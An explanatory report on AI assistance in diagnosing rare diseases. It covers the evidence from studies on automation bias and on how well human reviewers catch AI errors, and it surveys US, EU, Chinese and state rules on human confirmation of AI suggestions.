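Without the model, an analyst would have had to start again with thousands of variants per patient, so the model may well have saved time overall, but nobody measured this. Spichak (2026), in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, reports that the hospital plans to study time and cost savings, clinicians' effort, false positives and any changes in care.

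The load matters more if the hospital extends the process. Beggs estimates that about 2,000 families enrolled at the Manton Center still lack a diagnosis. At the same rate, analyzing their cases once would produce 4,000 to 12,000 candidates. The researchers hope to repeat the analysis as new findings appear, which would be practical only if the software left out candidates they had already rejected.

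Rockowitz and colleagues' project at the same hospital produced far fewer false leads. Their partly automated system searched the data of 2,144 patients and sent treating doctors candidate variants for only 42. The doctors considered the variants highly likely to be the cause in 33 of these patients, or 79% of those flagged and 1.5% of those searched. A strong suspicion is a lower standard than a confirmed diagnosis, and the patients differed from those in the o3 study, so the results do not show which system is better. Rockowitz and colleagues expect to find variants in many more patients by making their system more sensitive, which would probably also increase false leads.

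### What the study cannot show

The safeguards that follow the model's proposal test only what it has suggested, so they cannot recover a diagnosis it has missed. Some of the 358 cases without a diagnosis may have had an answer in the data, since in the trials the model failed in at least one run on 12 of the 57 solved neuromuscular cases. A family should therefore not take an unsuccessful search as evidence that the disease has no genetic cause.

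The reviewers could also see the model's confidence scores. Experts sometimes defer to wrong advice from AI, so the reviewers may have judged high-scoring candidates more favourably or given up on low-scoring ones too soon. A laboratory would catch a variant that wasn't there, but would be less likely to catch that reviewers had read the evidence for a real variant somewhat generously. Hiding the scores from one of the two reviewers would have shown whether the scores affected their judgements.

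The most important gap is the lack of a comparison group. Reopening old cases often produces diagnoses without a language model, because knowledge has advanced since. Rockowitz and colleagues cite studies in which reanalysis after one to five years solved 2% to 31% of cases. *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases* reports that researchers in Solve-RD, a European project, reprocessed old data with updated software and diagnosed 441 (11.6%) of 3,788 families with neurological or neuromuscular diseases.

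The Boston cases may have had more thorough analysis beforehand, so those higher figures don't mean that the other methods were better. But the figures make it impossible to say how many of the 18 diagnoses depended on the model. Researchers could find out by giving the same files to Exomiser, a newer language model and experts working without AI. Shringarpure could not recall whether the team had tested any other model. The study was also retrospective, so it does not show what would happen if doctors used the process with new patients.

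OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it supplied the model, its staff took part in the research and it helped support the study. The abstract also names the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development as a funder. The Manton Center will lead the next stage with a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, and plans to develop a low-cost tool that can work with different companies' models.

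The hospital is also an OpenAI customer. In an article about that relationship, OpenAI credits the hospital's "co-pilot geneticist" with more than 40 diagnoses to date, but this is the company's own claim, and the published study reports 18. In its account of the study, OpenAI warns that the results are not evidence that patients or doctors should use its models to diagnose disease.

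## What a human second opinion catches and what it misses

In the Boston study, at least two reviewers checked each of the model's candidates. The protection such a check gives patients depends on how many suggestions are wrong and how often a reviewer accepts a wrong one. For rare diseases, the number of wrong suggestions can be very large, even with an accurate program.

### How many alarms are false

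Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a program flags 99% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. Among a million people, it will flag 99 correctly and 9,999 incorrectly.

The table adds two more checks with invented rates. A careful reviewer accepts 95% of the correct alarms and 10% of the false ones. A laboratory test then confirms 99% of the correct ones and 0.1% of the false ones. The calculation assumes the three checks err independently.

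| After this step | Flagged, with the disease | Flagged, without it | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Reviewer | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Laboratory test | 93 | 1 | 99% |

The reviewer removes 90% of the false alarms, but more than 90% of the remaining alarms are false. The laboratory test is much better at removing them, because it passes false alarms at a hundredth of the reviewer's rate. When no such test exists, as with diseases that doctors recognise only from clinical signs, the patient depends on the reviewer alone.

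A human reviewer may also miss more cases when few alarms are correct. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who checks a hundred alarms to find one patient with the disease is in much the same position.

### How many wrong answers a reviewer lets through

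When a model gives one answer per case, a simple formula describes the reviewer as a filter:

errors passed = chance that the model is wrong × chance that the reviewer accepts a wrong answer

If the model is wrong in 20% of cases and the reviewer accepts 80% of its wrong answers, 16% of all cases end with an accepted error. If the reviewer accepts 60%, the figure is 12%.

Adding a second reviewer who also accepts 60% of wrong answers would cut the 12% to 7.2% if the two err independently. If they accept exactly the same errors, the figure stays at 12%. Most pairs will be somewhere in between. One expert has already accepted the errors that reach the second reviewer, so these errors are likely to be more persuasive than average.

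### Right and wrong advice on a rare kidney cancer

The acceptance rates of 80% and 60% come from an experiment at Asan Medical Center in Seoul. The Korean news report *AI의 희귀 질환 진단…최상의 판단 지점은 어디* (정, 2026) describes how a team including Namkug Kim and Yong Mee Cho developed an image classifier for fumarate hydratase-deficient renal cell carcinoma. This aggressive tumour makes up less than 0.4% of kidney cancers and looks much like other types under the microscope. Confirming it takes genetic or other additional tests, which doctors order only if they suspect the disease. Doctors initially suspected it in only 36% of the study's 39 patients. The World Health Organization first listed the tumour in 2016, so most pathologists did not learn about it in training.

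Twenty-one pathologists judged 30 difficult slides twice, two weeks apart, once with the classifier's answer and once without it. Seven specialised in urological tumours, seven in other fields, and seven were still in training. The pathologists' median accuracy was 60.0% without the classifier and 73.3% with it.

The classifier was wrong on five of the slides. The researchers divided the pathologists by how they used its advice. In the group of 14 that followed it readily, the typical pathologist accepted 80% of the wrong answers, compared with 60% in the more cautious group of seven. Some difference between the groups was likely, because the grouping reflected how people responded to the AI. Neither seniority nor specialty predicted who was cautious.

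Each pathologist's two judgements on each slide form a pair, which gives 630 pairs in all. They show where the wrong answers came from.

| Pathologist without AI | AI's answer | Pairs | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 367 | 331 | 36 |
| Wrong | Right | 158 | 91 | 67 |
| Right | Wrong | 37 | 22 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 68 | 8 | 60 |

The AI was wrong in 105 pairs, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 75 of them, or 71%. But in 60 of those 75, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. So the AI could have led a pathologist to change a right answer to a wrong one in at most 15 pairs.

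Even some of these 15 may be ordinary inconsistency, since people who read the same slide twice sometimes change their minds. But pathologists who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer in 10% of pairs when the AI was right and in 41% when it was wrong, so its advice probably did mislead some of them.

A reviewer can therefore miss an AI's error for two reasons. One is automation bias, where the reviewer would have been right without the AI. Changing how the AI presents its answer might help with that. The other reason, which was more common in this experiment, is that the reviewer doesn't know the answer either. Only someone with different knowledge, or new evidence such as a laboratory test, can correct such an error.

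Pathologists who kept a right answer despite wrong advice took a median of 43 seconds with the AI, while those who switched to a wrong one took 27. Resisting bad advice may take extra thought, but the slides in the two groups could have differed in difficulty.

According to 정, the pathologists also agreed with one another more when they used the AI, with kappa rising from 0.311 to 0.482. Part of this increase reflects more right answers, but some of it may come from pathologists sharing the AI's mistakes, which would make a second pathologist who also uses the AI a weaker check.

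Half of the slides in the experiment contained the rare cancer, so the results do not show how people would respond if nearly every alarm were false. The AI caught 13 of those 15 slides and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 15. At the same rates, it would correctly flag three or four of every 1,000 unselected kidney cancers and wrongly flag about 200. It would be more sensible for a laboratory to use the AI on tumours that already look suspicious.

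### Automation bias in other diagnoses

*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (2020), by Kiani and colleagues, provides a clearer measure of how right and wrong advice affect specialists. Eleven pathologists each classified 80 slides as one of two types of liver cancer. They read every slide twice, at least two weeks apart, once with an AI assistant and once without.

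The assistant was right about 84% of the slides. Average accuracy rose only from 89.8% to 91.4%, which could have been chance, but the change was small because two larger effects partly offset each other. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* reports that the assistant multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.289 when its own answer was right and by 0.253 when its answer was wrong.

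A pathologist who would be right 90% of the time alone has 9 to 1 odds of being right. Right advice from the assistant raises her odds to 38.6 to 1, or 97%, while wrong advice lowers them to 2.3 to 1, or 69%. Because she loses nearly three times as much accuracy from wrong advice as she gains from right advice, the assistant has to be right at least 73% of the time to be worth using.

If the same odds ratios applied to someone who was right half the time alone, right advice would raise that to 81% and wrong advice would lower it to 20%. The gain and loss would be about equal, so an assistant that was right in half of the cases would be enough to avoid lowering that person's accuracy. An AI that helps a beginner can therefore make an expert less accurate. Real odds ratios will vary with the reader and the slide, but the pattern should hold whenever an expert has little left to gain.

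In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every experience level gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the least experienced radiologists and about 46% for the most experienced, who still accepted many of the errors.

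Pathologists looking for cancer and its precursors made similar mistakes in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*. Eight sets of AI-assisted reviews covered 115 cases, which gave 312 readings of slides with cancer. The pathologists got the diagnosis wrong in 35 of these readings, and the model had also been wrong in 19 of those 35. The 19 shared errors came from only six cases, all with low confidence scores from the model. Some slides had technical flaws, and some showed an invasive tumour beneath a surface that looked normal.

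The pathologist had found the cancer when working without the AI in only five of these readings, from four of the six cases. That is about a quarter of the shared errors, close to the one-fifth at Asan. In both experiments, most of the AI errors that a human failed to catch were probably errors the human would have made without the AI.

Specialists also tended to make less harmful mistakes, a benefit that doesn't show up when answers are counted only as right or wrong. One head-and-neck specialist who missed a cancer accepted a diagnosis of high-grade dysplasia, a serious precancerous change. Another rejected the model's suggestion of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade, which was still wrong but would have led to closer attention.

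### When the list does not contain the disease

A language model usually gives a doctor several suggestions, so the doctor has to choose among them. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 28 physicians at West China Hospital in Chengdu. Each physician diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases from their admission records. The physicians answered first on their own, again after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and a third time after reading the model's reasoning.

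The list helped the less experienced doctors. Physicians who had just finished their residency and attending physicians from other specialties started well behind the blood specialists, but no longer differed significantly from them after seeing the list. The specialists did not improve significantly, though with only seven doctors in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

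When the list lacked the right disease, the doctors' answers hardly ever improved. The odds that an answer stayed the same or got worse were about 46 times higher than after a list that contained the disease, though this estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 6 to nearly 5,900. A doctor who was already wrong, saw ten more wrong diseases and stayed wrong counts as "unchanged", although the model may not have misled anyone. The result therefore doesn't show that the list caused the doctors' errors.

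Reading the model's reasoning also brought no significant improvement over seeing the list alone, and doctors who had seen a wrong list did no better after reading the reasoning. When the model has missed the disease, its reasoning can only cover why the other candidates fit.

The doctors rated the model's help much lower when its list was wrong. But they learned the true diagnosis before giving their ratings, so this doesn't mean they had noticed the problem in time.

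The first part of the study gives another reason to expect a model and the person checking it to make the same errors, because a vague record can lead both to the wrong diagnosis. Yu and colleagues ran seven language models on 158 admission records and compared the results with the diagnoses that doctors had written on admission. The models tended to do better on the cases where the doctors had done better, with a correlation of 0.565. They were weakest on four diseases whose records contained fewer telltale terms.

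The overlap between the diseases that doctors and models identified was far from complete. In some cases a model listed a disease that the admitting doctor had missed, and in others the doctor was right but the model left the disease out of its ten suggestions. A second opinion helps in these cases, whether it comes from the doctor or the model.

### More right answers and more confident mistakes

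The most direct test on rare diseases is a randomised trial of RaDaR, the open model that Chen and colleagues trained on real and synthetic cases. They recruited 84 physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals in January 2026, and 76 finished. Each received five cases from their own specialty, with the text cut off before the diagnosis or any decisive test. The physicians first answered from their own knowledge, then tried the same cases again. For the second attempt, one group had internet search and was told not to use any language model, while the other had both internet search and RaDaR.

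Working alone, physicians in the internet group got 11.50% of cases right, and those in the RaDaR group got 13.33%. With their assigned help, they got 28.00% and 49.44% right, respectively. The RaDaR group's lead of 21.44 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 11.20 to 31.68, so the benefit was almost certainly real. Both groups spent just under four minutes on a case.

After each case, the physicians also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The RaDaR group gave 65.9% of its wrong diagnoses a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 27.1% in the internet group. The table combines these percentages with the accuracy figures.

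| Result | Internet only (200 cases) | Internet and RaDaR (180 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Wrong, high confidence | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Wrong, lower confidence | 52.5% | 17.2% |

For every 100 cases, RaDaR added about 21 correct diagnoses and about 14 wrong ones that doctors were confident in. These replaced wrong diagnoses that doctors were unsure of.

An unsure doctor will probably order another test or ask a colleague, while a confident one may stop looking. The trial did not follow what the doctors would have done next, so it can't show whether the confident mistakes would have harmed patients more than the extra correct diagnoses helped them. A confident mistake might delay the right diagnosis by only a few weeks if a genetic test can settle the question, but it could do much more harm if doctors start treatment based on it.

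The confidence analysis was exploratory, and the trial does not distinguish between errors doctors adopted from RaDaR and errors they made themselves. Every case involved a rare disease, so the trial could not measure false alarms in patients without one.

### What human second opinions achieve without AI

Human diagnosis is a fallible standard for comparison. In an opinion article for the medical news site STAT, Manrai and Rodman cite an estimate that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year. They also cite a study in which 23% of hospital patients who got worse and moved to intensive care had experienced a diagnostic error.

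A second doctor often changes the diagnosis. In 2017, Van Such and colleagues examined the records of 286 patients whom other clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic. The final diagnosis matched the original in 12% of cases, refined it in 66% and was distinctly different in 21%. These patients had been referred because they were hard to diagnose, and the second doctors usually had new test results. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often a second opinion would change a routine diagnosis, or of how much of the change came from the doctor rather than the tests.

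In 2016, Elmore and colleagues isolated the effect of extra readers using 115 pathologists' readings of 240 breast biopsies, which they compared with an expert panel's conclusions. A single pathologist disagreed with the panel 24.7% of the time. When the researchers simulated having two pathologists read every biopsy independently and a third settle any disagreement, the error rate fell to 18.1%.

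If every biopsy had been equally difficult and the errors independent, at least two of three pathologists would have been wrong only about 15% of the time. The gap suggests that most pathologists would misread certain biopsies. The rule removed roughly a quarter of the errors, and the pathologists at Asan rejected a similar share of the AI's wrong answers (30 of 105). The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but neither result supports relying on a second human to catch nearly every error.

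### Who should judge first

One defence against automation bias is to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, and equally so whether the AI was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with the AI. The extra step did not make them slower.

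Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the model's advice makes a reviewer more independent, but no better at telling good advice from bad. It helps most when a skilled doctor is reviewing a weak model. A beginner who defends a first guess against a good model will lose some of the benefit of its advice.

The order mattered less in a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases with a language model. Those who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the first two could have been chance. In both arrangements, the model summarized where the two opinions agreed and differed, which may have encouraged the clinicians to consider the other view. The model alone scored 90%, so always following it would have done at least as well on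 these cases.

The physicians in the RaDaR trial and in the study by Yu and colleagues also recorded their own answers first. The confident mistakes and the failure to get past a wrong list still occurred, so recording an answer first is not sufficient protection.

Recording the doctor's first answer before they see the AI's answer also lets the hospital compare it with the final decision. If doctors often abandon right answers after seeing the AI's, the hospital will find this in an audit. Without the first answer, it can't tell an error the AI caused from one the doctor would have made anyway.

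Hiding the model's confidence score is another option, since a high score may persuade a reviewer more than the evidence warrants. But all six cases behind the shared cancer errors had low scores, so a warning might have prompted closer reading. In a 2020 experiment outside medicine, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but did not make joint human-model decisions more accurate.

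A hospital could hide the score from the first reviewer and have software send low-scoring cases to a second person, who would read them without seeing the AI's answer. Yu and colleagues suggest a related approach in which software withholds answers below a confidence threshold and requests more information or a manual check. Both approaches depend on the model's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong, so a confident error would still go through the ordinary review.

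The AI can also provide the second opinion. The doctor makes the diagnosis as usual, and the hospital has the case reviewed again only if the model gives a different diagnosis. This limits the number of extra reviews, but it doesn't help when the doctor and the model make the same mistake. The hospital also has to decide who settles disagreements. If that person can see which answer came from the model, a preference for or against machines may influence the result.

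In breast screening, AI can help decide which mammograms need two human readers. In a Swedish trial with 80,033 women, Lång and colleagues compared this approach with the standard practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. Their first results, from 2023, showed 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.1 without it, while radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Nobody could recruit enough patients to repeat such a trial for most rare diseases.

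### Loss of skill

The filter formula treats the reviewer's acceptance rate as fixed, but it may change as people get used to the AI. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres, where doctors had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

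This is a worrying drop for experienced doctors over a few months. However, the study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. The study also concerned a visual search that doctors perform many times a week, which is unlike making a diagnosis from an unusual set of symptoms.

The formula can be used to estimate how many more errors diagnostic reviewers would accept if they suffered a similar loss. Suppose a reviewer who once accepted 60% of the model's wrong answers came to accept 80%. If the model is wrong in 20% of cases, accepted errors would rise from 12% to 16% of all cases. With the original reviewer, the model's error rate would have to rise to about 27% to produce the same increase. Less careful review can therefore cancel out the benefit of a better model.

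Many doctors have little skill in recognising rare diseases, so they have little to lose. A pathologist who trained before 2016, for example, may never have learned to recognise the kidney cancer in the Asan study. The greater risk is that trainees who always start from an AI's list of possible diagnoses won't learn to assemble their own. They would then depend on the AI most in cases where its list is incomplete.

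Trainees could also learn from these tools. Yu and colleagues recommend that they use the suggested diagnoses, under supervision, to compare related diseases and look for faults in the model's reasoning. Their study measured how doctors performed while they could see the suggestions, so it does not show that anyone retained the knowledge. Researchers would need to test the doctors again later without the AI to find out. Hospitals could also test reviewers regularly by giving them some cases without the AI and a few with suggestions the hospital knows are wrong.

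### When another approval does more harm than good

Reviewers also reject correct answers. In the Asan experiment, the AI was right in 525 pairs, but the pathologists gave the wrong answer in 103 of them, or 20%. The AI alone was right on 25 of the 30 slides (83%), while the pathologists using it were right in 72% of their readings. Human review lowered accuracy on these slides, but people are still needed to decide what to do about a result and to notice problems other than the one the classifier checks for.

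Adding a reviewer can increase or reduce this loss, depending on the rule for combining the reviewers' opinions. Suppose a model makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them right. Each reviewer accepts 80% of the right suggestions and 60% of the wrong ones, and the reviewers err independently.

| Rule | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 64 | 12 |
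| Two reviewers, both must accept | 51 | 7 |
| Two reviewers, one acceptance is enough | 77 | 17 |

Requiring both reviewers to accept a suggestion blocks about 5 more wrong suggestions than relying on a single reviewer, but also loses about 13 more right ones. That may be justified before surgery or a drug with severe side effects. It makes less sense when deciding whether to order a harmless confirmatory test, because rejecting a correct suggestion may leave a patient undiagnosed for years. In that case it is better to follow up any suggestion that either reviewer finds plausible, as long as the laboratory can handle the extra tests. Hospitals don't always have this choice, since law or professional rules may determine who has to approve what.

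The time a reader spends on each case is rarely the main drawback of AI assistance. *Assessment of deep learning assistance for the pathological diagnosis of gastric cancer* reports that 16 pathologists needed an average of 22.68 seconds per slide with AI and 26.37 without it. They also found 90.63% of the cancers with AI, compared with 82.75% without it, and false alarms did not change significantly.

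Waiting for a second expert can take much longer than reading the case, particularly for a disease that only a few people in the country know well. Requiring two such experts to review every suggestion would use up their time on the many false alarms and make the patients whose suggestions were right wait longer. A hospital can avoid some of this delay by starting a low-risk test after the first review and waiting for the second only before making a final diagnosis or giving hazardous treatment.

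## Where human confirmation is required, and in what form

Hospitals can generally decide how many people check an AI's suggestion. The American, European and Chinese rules described here leave a diagnosis to one responsible clinician, and none requires a second human opinion when AI has suggested a rare disease. In the Boston study, at least two people reviewed each candidate because the researchers designed it that way.

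US federal device law and much of the EU's AI Act apply to the companies that make the software, while some US state laws and China's rules on online care apply directly to clinicians and hospitals.

### The American exemption for software a doctor can check

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from US device rules. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is nonbinding guidance, explains how the agency applies the Act's four conditions for this exemption.

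The software must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms or a single test result, and must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as DNA sequences. It must support a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

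The condition concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a program can meet it even if the doctor never looks at the explanation. The word "independently" does not require the doctor to judge the case before seeing the program's answer, or a second doctor to take part.

To satisfy this condition, the FDA recommends that developers state whom the software is for, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and which of the patient's data were missing or unusual. One of its examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer discloses that it trained the program on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, but not which facts from the record the program uses or which most influenced a recommendation. Because doctors cannot review the basis of its advice, the program is a device.

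The FDA also holds that a doctor making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time for such a review, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The omission could matter for a seriously ill newborn, who may need a diagnosis within days.

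The table applies the guidance to the kinds of software discussed so far. Its entries are inferences from the FDA's definitions and examples, not rulings on particular products.

| Software | Input | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| LIRICAL without DNA data | HPO terms | Exempt if the doctor can review the basis |
| LIRICAL or Exomiser with DNA data | A file of variants | Device |
| Facial-analysis software | A photograph | Device |
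| Language model reading notes | Written medical information | Depends on whether the doctor can review the basis |

Software is therefore not exempt just because its results are easy to check. LIRICAL shows how much each finding contributed, but it becomes a device when it analyses a file of variants. Software sold to do what the Boston team did would also count as a device, because the team's model read a table of variants. Even a family photo counts as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose.

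### How the exemption applies to generative models

The guidance includes AI techniques among the methods that developers should describe, but it has no separate rules for generative models. A model that suggests diagnoses from written notes could meet the first three conditions. The FDA accepts ranked lists. It also does not intend to enforce device rules against software that names a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable, the software meets the other conditions, and a professional finalises the result.

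The fourth condition is harder to meet because a language model bases its explanation on the diagnosis it has just named, so the explanation may not show which facts influenced the choice. A developer could reply that accurate references let a doctor judge the diagnosis on its merits, however the model reached it. The FDA allows other ways of meeting the condition, but its guidance does not make clear whether accurate references are enough.

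Generative models also accept almost anything a user types or uploads. A program intended only for written notes might receive a scan or a file of genetic variants, either of which would normally make the software a medical device. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's August discussion paper raises questions about such boundaries.

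The paper also suggests assessing risk by how independently a program acts and how serious a wrong answer could be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the first scale runs from general information, through advice that steers the user towards an action and action under a clinician's supervision, to fully autonomous action. Telling the user to consult a doctor would not make the advice less directive. Programs for patients might count as riskier than programs for doctors, because patients are less able to check the answer.

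If the FDA adopted these ideas, they would affect how much evidence a manufacturer needs, but Innolitics' summary mentions no requirement for two clinicians to approve a diagnosis.

### State laws on reviewing AI output

Since September 2025, Texas's *S.B. No. 1188* has allowed health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they act within the scope of their licence and no other law forbids the use. They must review all records created with AI, following Texas Medical Board standards, and tell patients that they use the technology. A negligent violation can cost up to $5,000 and a knowing one up to $25,000.

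The practitioner who uses the AI also does the review. The law does not require a second reader or a provisional diagnosis made without the AI. A doctor could read an AI-written record carefully, find that it matched the patient's chart and still miss that the suggested disease was wrong.

Most of the newer state laws concern other subjects. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) counted more than 280 health-related AI bills by mid-2026, of which 33 had become law in 22 states. Those on clinical care deal mainly with mental health. In Colorado and Maine, for example, a licensed professional must review any treatment plan or recommendation that AI generates for therapy.

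Insurance decisions have received more attention than diagnosis. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota passed laws in 2026 that forbid insurers from using AI to refuse coverage without human review. In these states, a patient whose insurer won't pay for genome sequencing has a specific right to that review. When a doctor uses AI to choose a diagnosis, the patient usually depends on the ordinary rules of medical practice, which hold the doctor responsible for a careless diagnosis regardless of the tool used.

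### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Most diagnostic software falls into this class because EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale.

Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight measures should match the system's level of risk and autonomy.

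The article names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, particularly when a system gives information or recommendations for a human decision, as diagnostic software typically does. But overseers who are aware of the bias can still fail to resist it, and the article does not set a maximum rate at which they may accept wrong advice.

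Article 26 also requires the hospital or other organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A hospital would not meet this standard if it assigned oversight to an untrained junior doctor who had no power to reject the system's suggestions.

Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that picks a person out of a crowd by their face, before the organisation using the system may act on it. Lawmakers can relax this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule does not apply to facial-analysis software that suggests a genetic syndrome, because that software looks for a disease and does not identify the patient.

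The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. The duties may still change for diagnostic software, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to remove medical devices from the group to which the high-risk rules apply directly.

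### Chinese rules against replacing the doctor

China's most explicit rules concern online care. In 2022, the National Health Commission and the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine issued trial rules for supervising internet diagnosis and treatment. Doctors must verify their identity before seeing patients online, and neither other people nor AI software may impersonate or replace them. The doctor who sees the patient must personally write any prescription, and the rules forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically.

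These rules do not prevent AI from suggesting a diagnosis, as long as a doctor provides the care. They do not directly cover a doctor who uses AI on a hospital ward. The more general Law on Doctors applies there, and it requires doctors to personally examine or investigate a case before they treat the patient or sign a medical certificate. Both sets of rules make an identifiable doctor responsible, and neither of these provisions requires a second doctor.

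Peking Union Medical College Hospital announced in February 2025 that a rare-disease model it had developed with the Chinese Academy of Sciences was entering clinical use. Under the Law on Doctors, the treating doctor remains responsible for deciding whether to accept the model's suggestion. Any stricter check would have to come from the hospital's own policy.

### Who reviews what in three systems

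The laws leave much of the detail to whoever runs the system. The reviewer may see every decision or only a few, and may be able to stop an action or only find out about it later.

RESCUE, a system at Boston Children's Hospital, uses several language-model agents to find patients who should have exome or genome sequencing, but it does not name a disease. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues (2026) tested it on the hospital's past records. A trained classifier first scores each patient based on previous diagnoses, and a rule-based program called ThinkRare separately flags patients. One of the agents then reads up to ten of each patient's notes, removes patients who have already had the relevant tests and judges whether sequencing is medically necessary.

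The result is a list of patients whose doctors or families the hospital might contact. Liu and colleagues do not describe a rule requiring a clinician to approve the list. A clinician would still have to order sequencing and could decline to.

In the test, a genetic counsellor reviewed 15 charts from the high-scoring group and 15 from a low-scoring group without knowing the system's ratings. The counsellor judged that 12 of the 15 high-scoring patients (80%) needed testing and that the hospital could act on this. With so few charts, the true share could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%. One other patient met the medical criteria but already had a test order that the agent had missed.

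A clinician who approved every name on the list would still see only the patients the system had selected. When Liu and colleagues required both a fairly high score and a flag from ThinkRare, the list included only 3.5% of 2,049 eligible patients from a registry of children with rare diseases. The agent that read the notes removed 31 of the 152 patients in the highest-scoring group because it found signs of earlier testing. A hospital could check a sample of the patients the system excludes, since a wrongly excluded patient doesn't appear on the list for a clinician to review.

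The team also found that agents with only written instructions were hard to control and their behaviour was hard to reproduce. The researchers therefore gave the agents database queries and programs that people had already checked. This moved part of the human review to before the system had seen any patient.

A pilot in Utah shows how human review can shrink over time. Doctronic, a company that uses AI to renew prescriptions, has an agreement with the state that relaxes some of its usual rules. Manatt Health describes three phases:

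| Phase | Physicians' review | Can they stop a renewal? |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 patients | Every decision, before it goes to the pharmacy | Yes |
| Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | No, but they can correct it |
| Later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus difficult cases | Only afterwards |

If physicians found no dangerous error among the first 250 patients, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of such errors at about 1.2%. If they found none among all 1,250, the limit would be about 0.24%. The later phases would therefore begin with fairly weak evidence about rare mistakes. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that only licensed practitioners should oversee refills. State officials refused, partly because physicians were still reviewing every renewal in advance.

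According to Manatt Health, UpDoc, a program that talks to patients between appointments, can adjust their medication doses within limits their clinician has set in advance. The clinician does not have to approve each change. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, describes UpDoc as a conversational language model around a deterministic treatment protocol, so the language model does not choose the dose freely.

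Official and industry accounts differ on whether UpDoc is the first generative AI device. Manatt Health and Innolitics report that the FDA has cleared it, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. The deterministic protocol may explain the difference, although neither account confirms this.

UpDoc's approach would be hard to apply to rare diseases. A clinician can set a safe range for a drug dose, but there is no comparable range for a diagnosis that nobody has thought of. DeepRare instead gives doctors references that they can check before accepting a suggestion. In *AI agents in clinical practice*, Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) placed the evidence for DeepRare in the second-lowest of their four levels, a preprint and tests on existing datasets. That evidence does not show how often doctors using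 DeepRare in ordinary care reject its suggestions, or whether they are right to do so.

### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening comes closest to requiring a second opinion. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and they or a third colleague settle disagreements. This practice predates modern AI and exists because a single reader misses some cancers. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

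In the ScreenTrustCAD study (Dembrower et al., 2023), researchers in Stockholm tested whether AI could replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. Two radiologists and an AI program read the mammograms of 55,581 women, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed whether to call the woman back.

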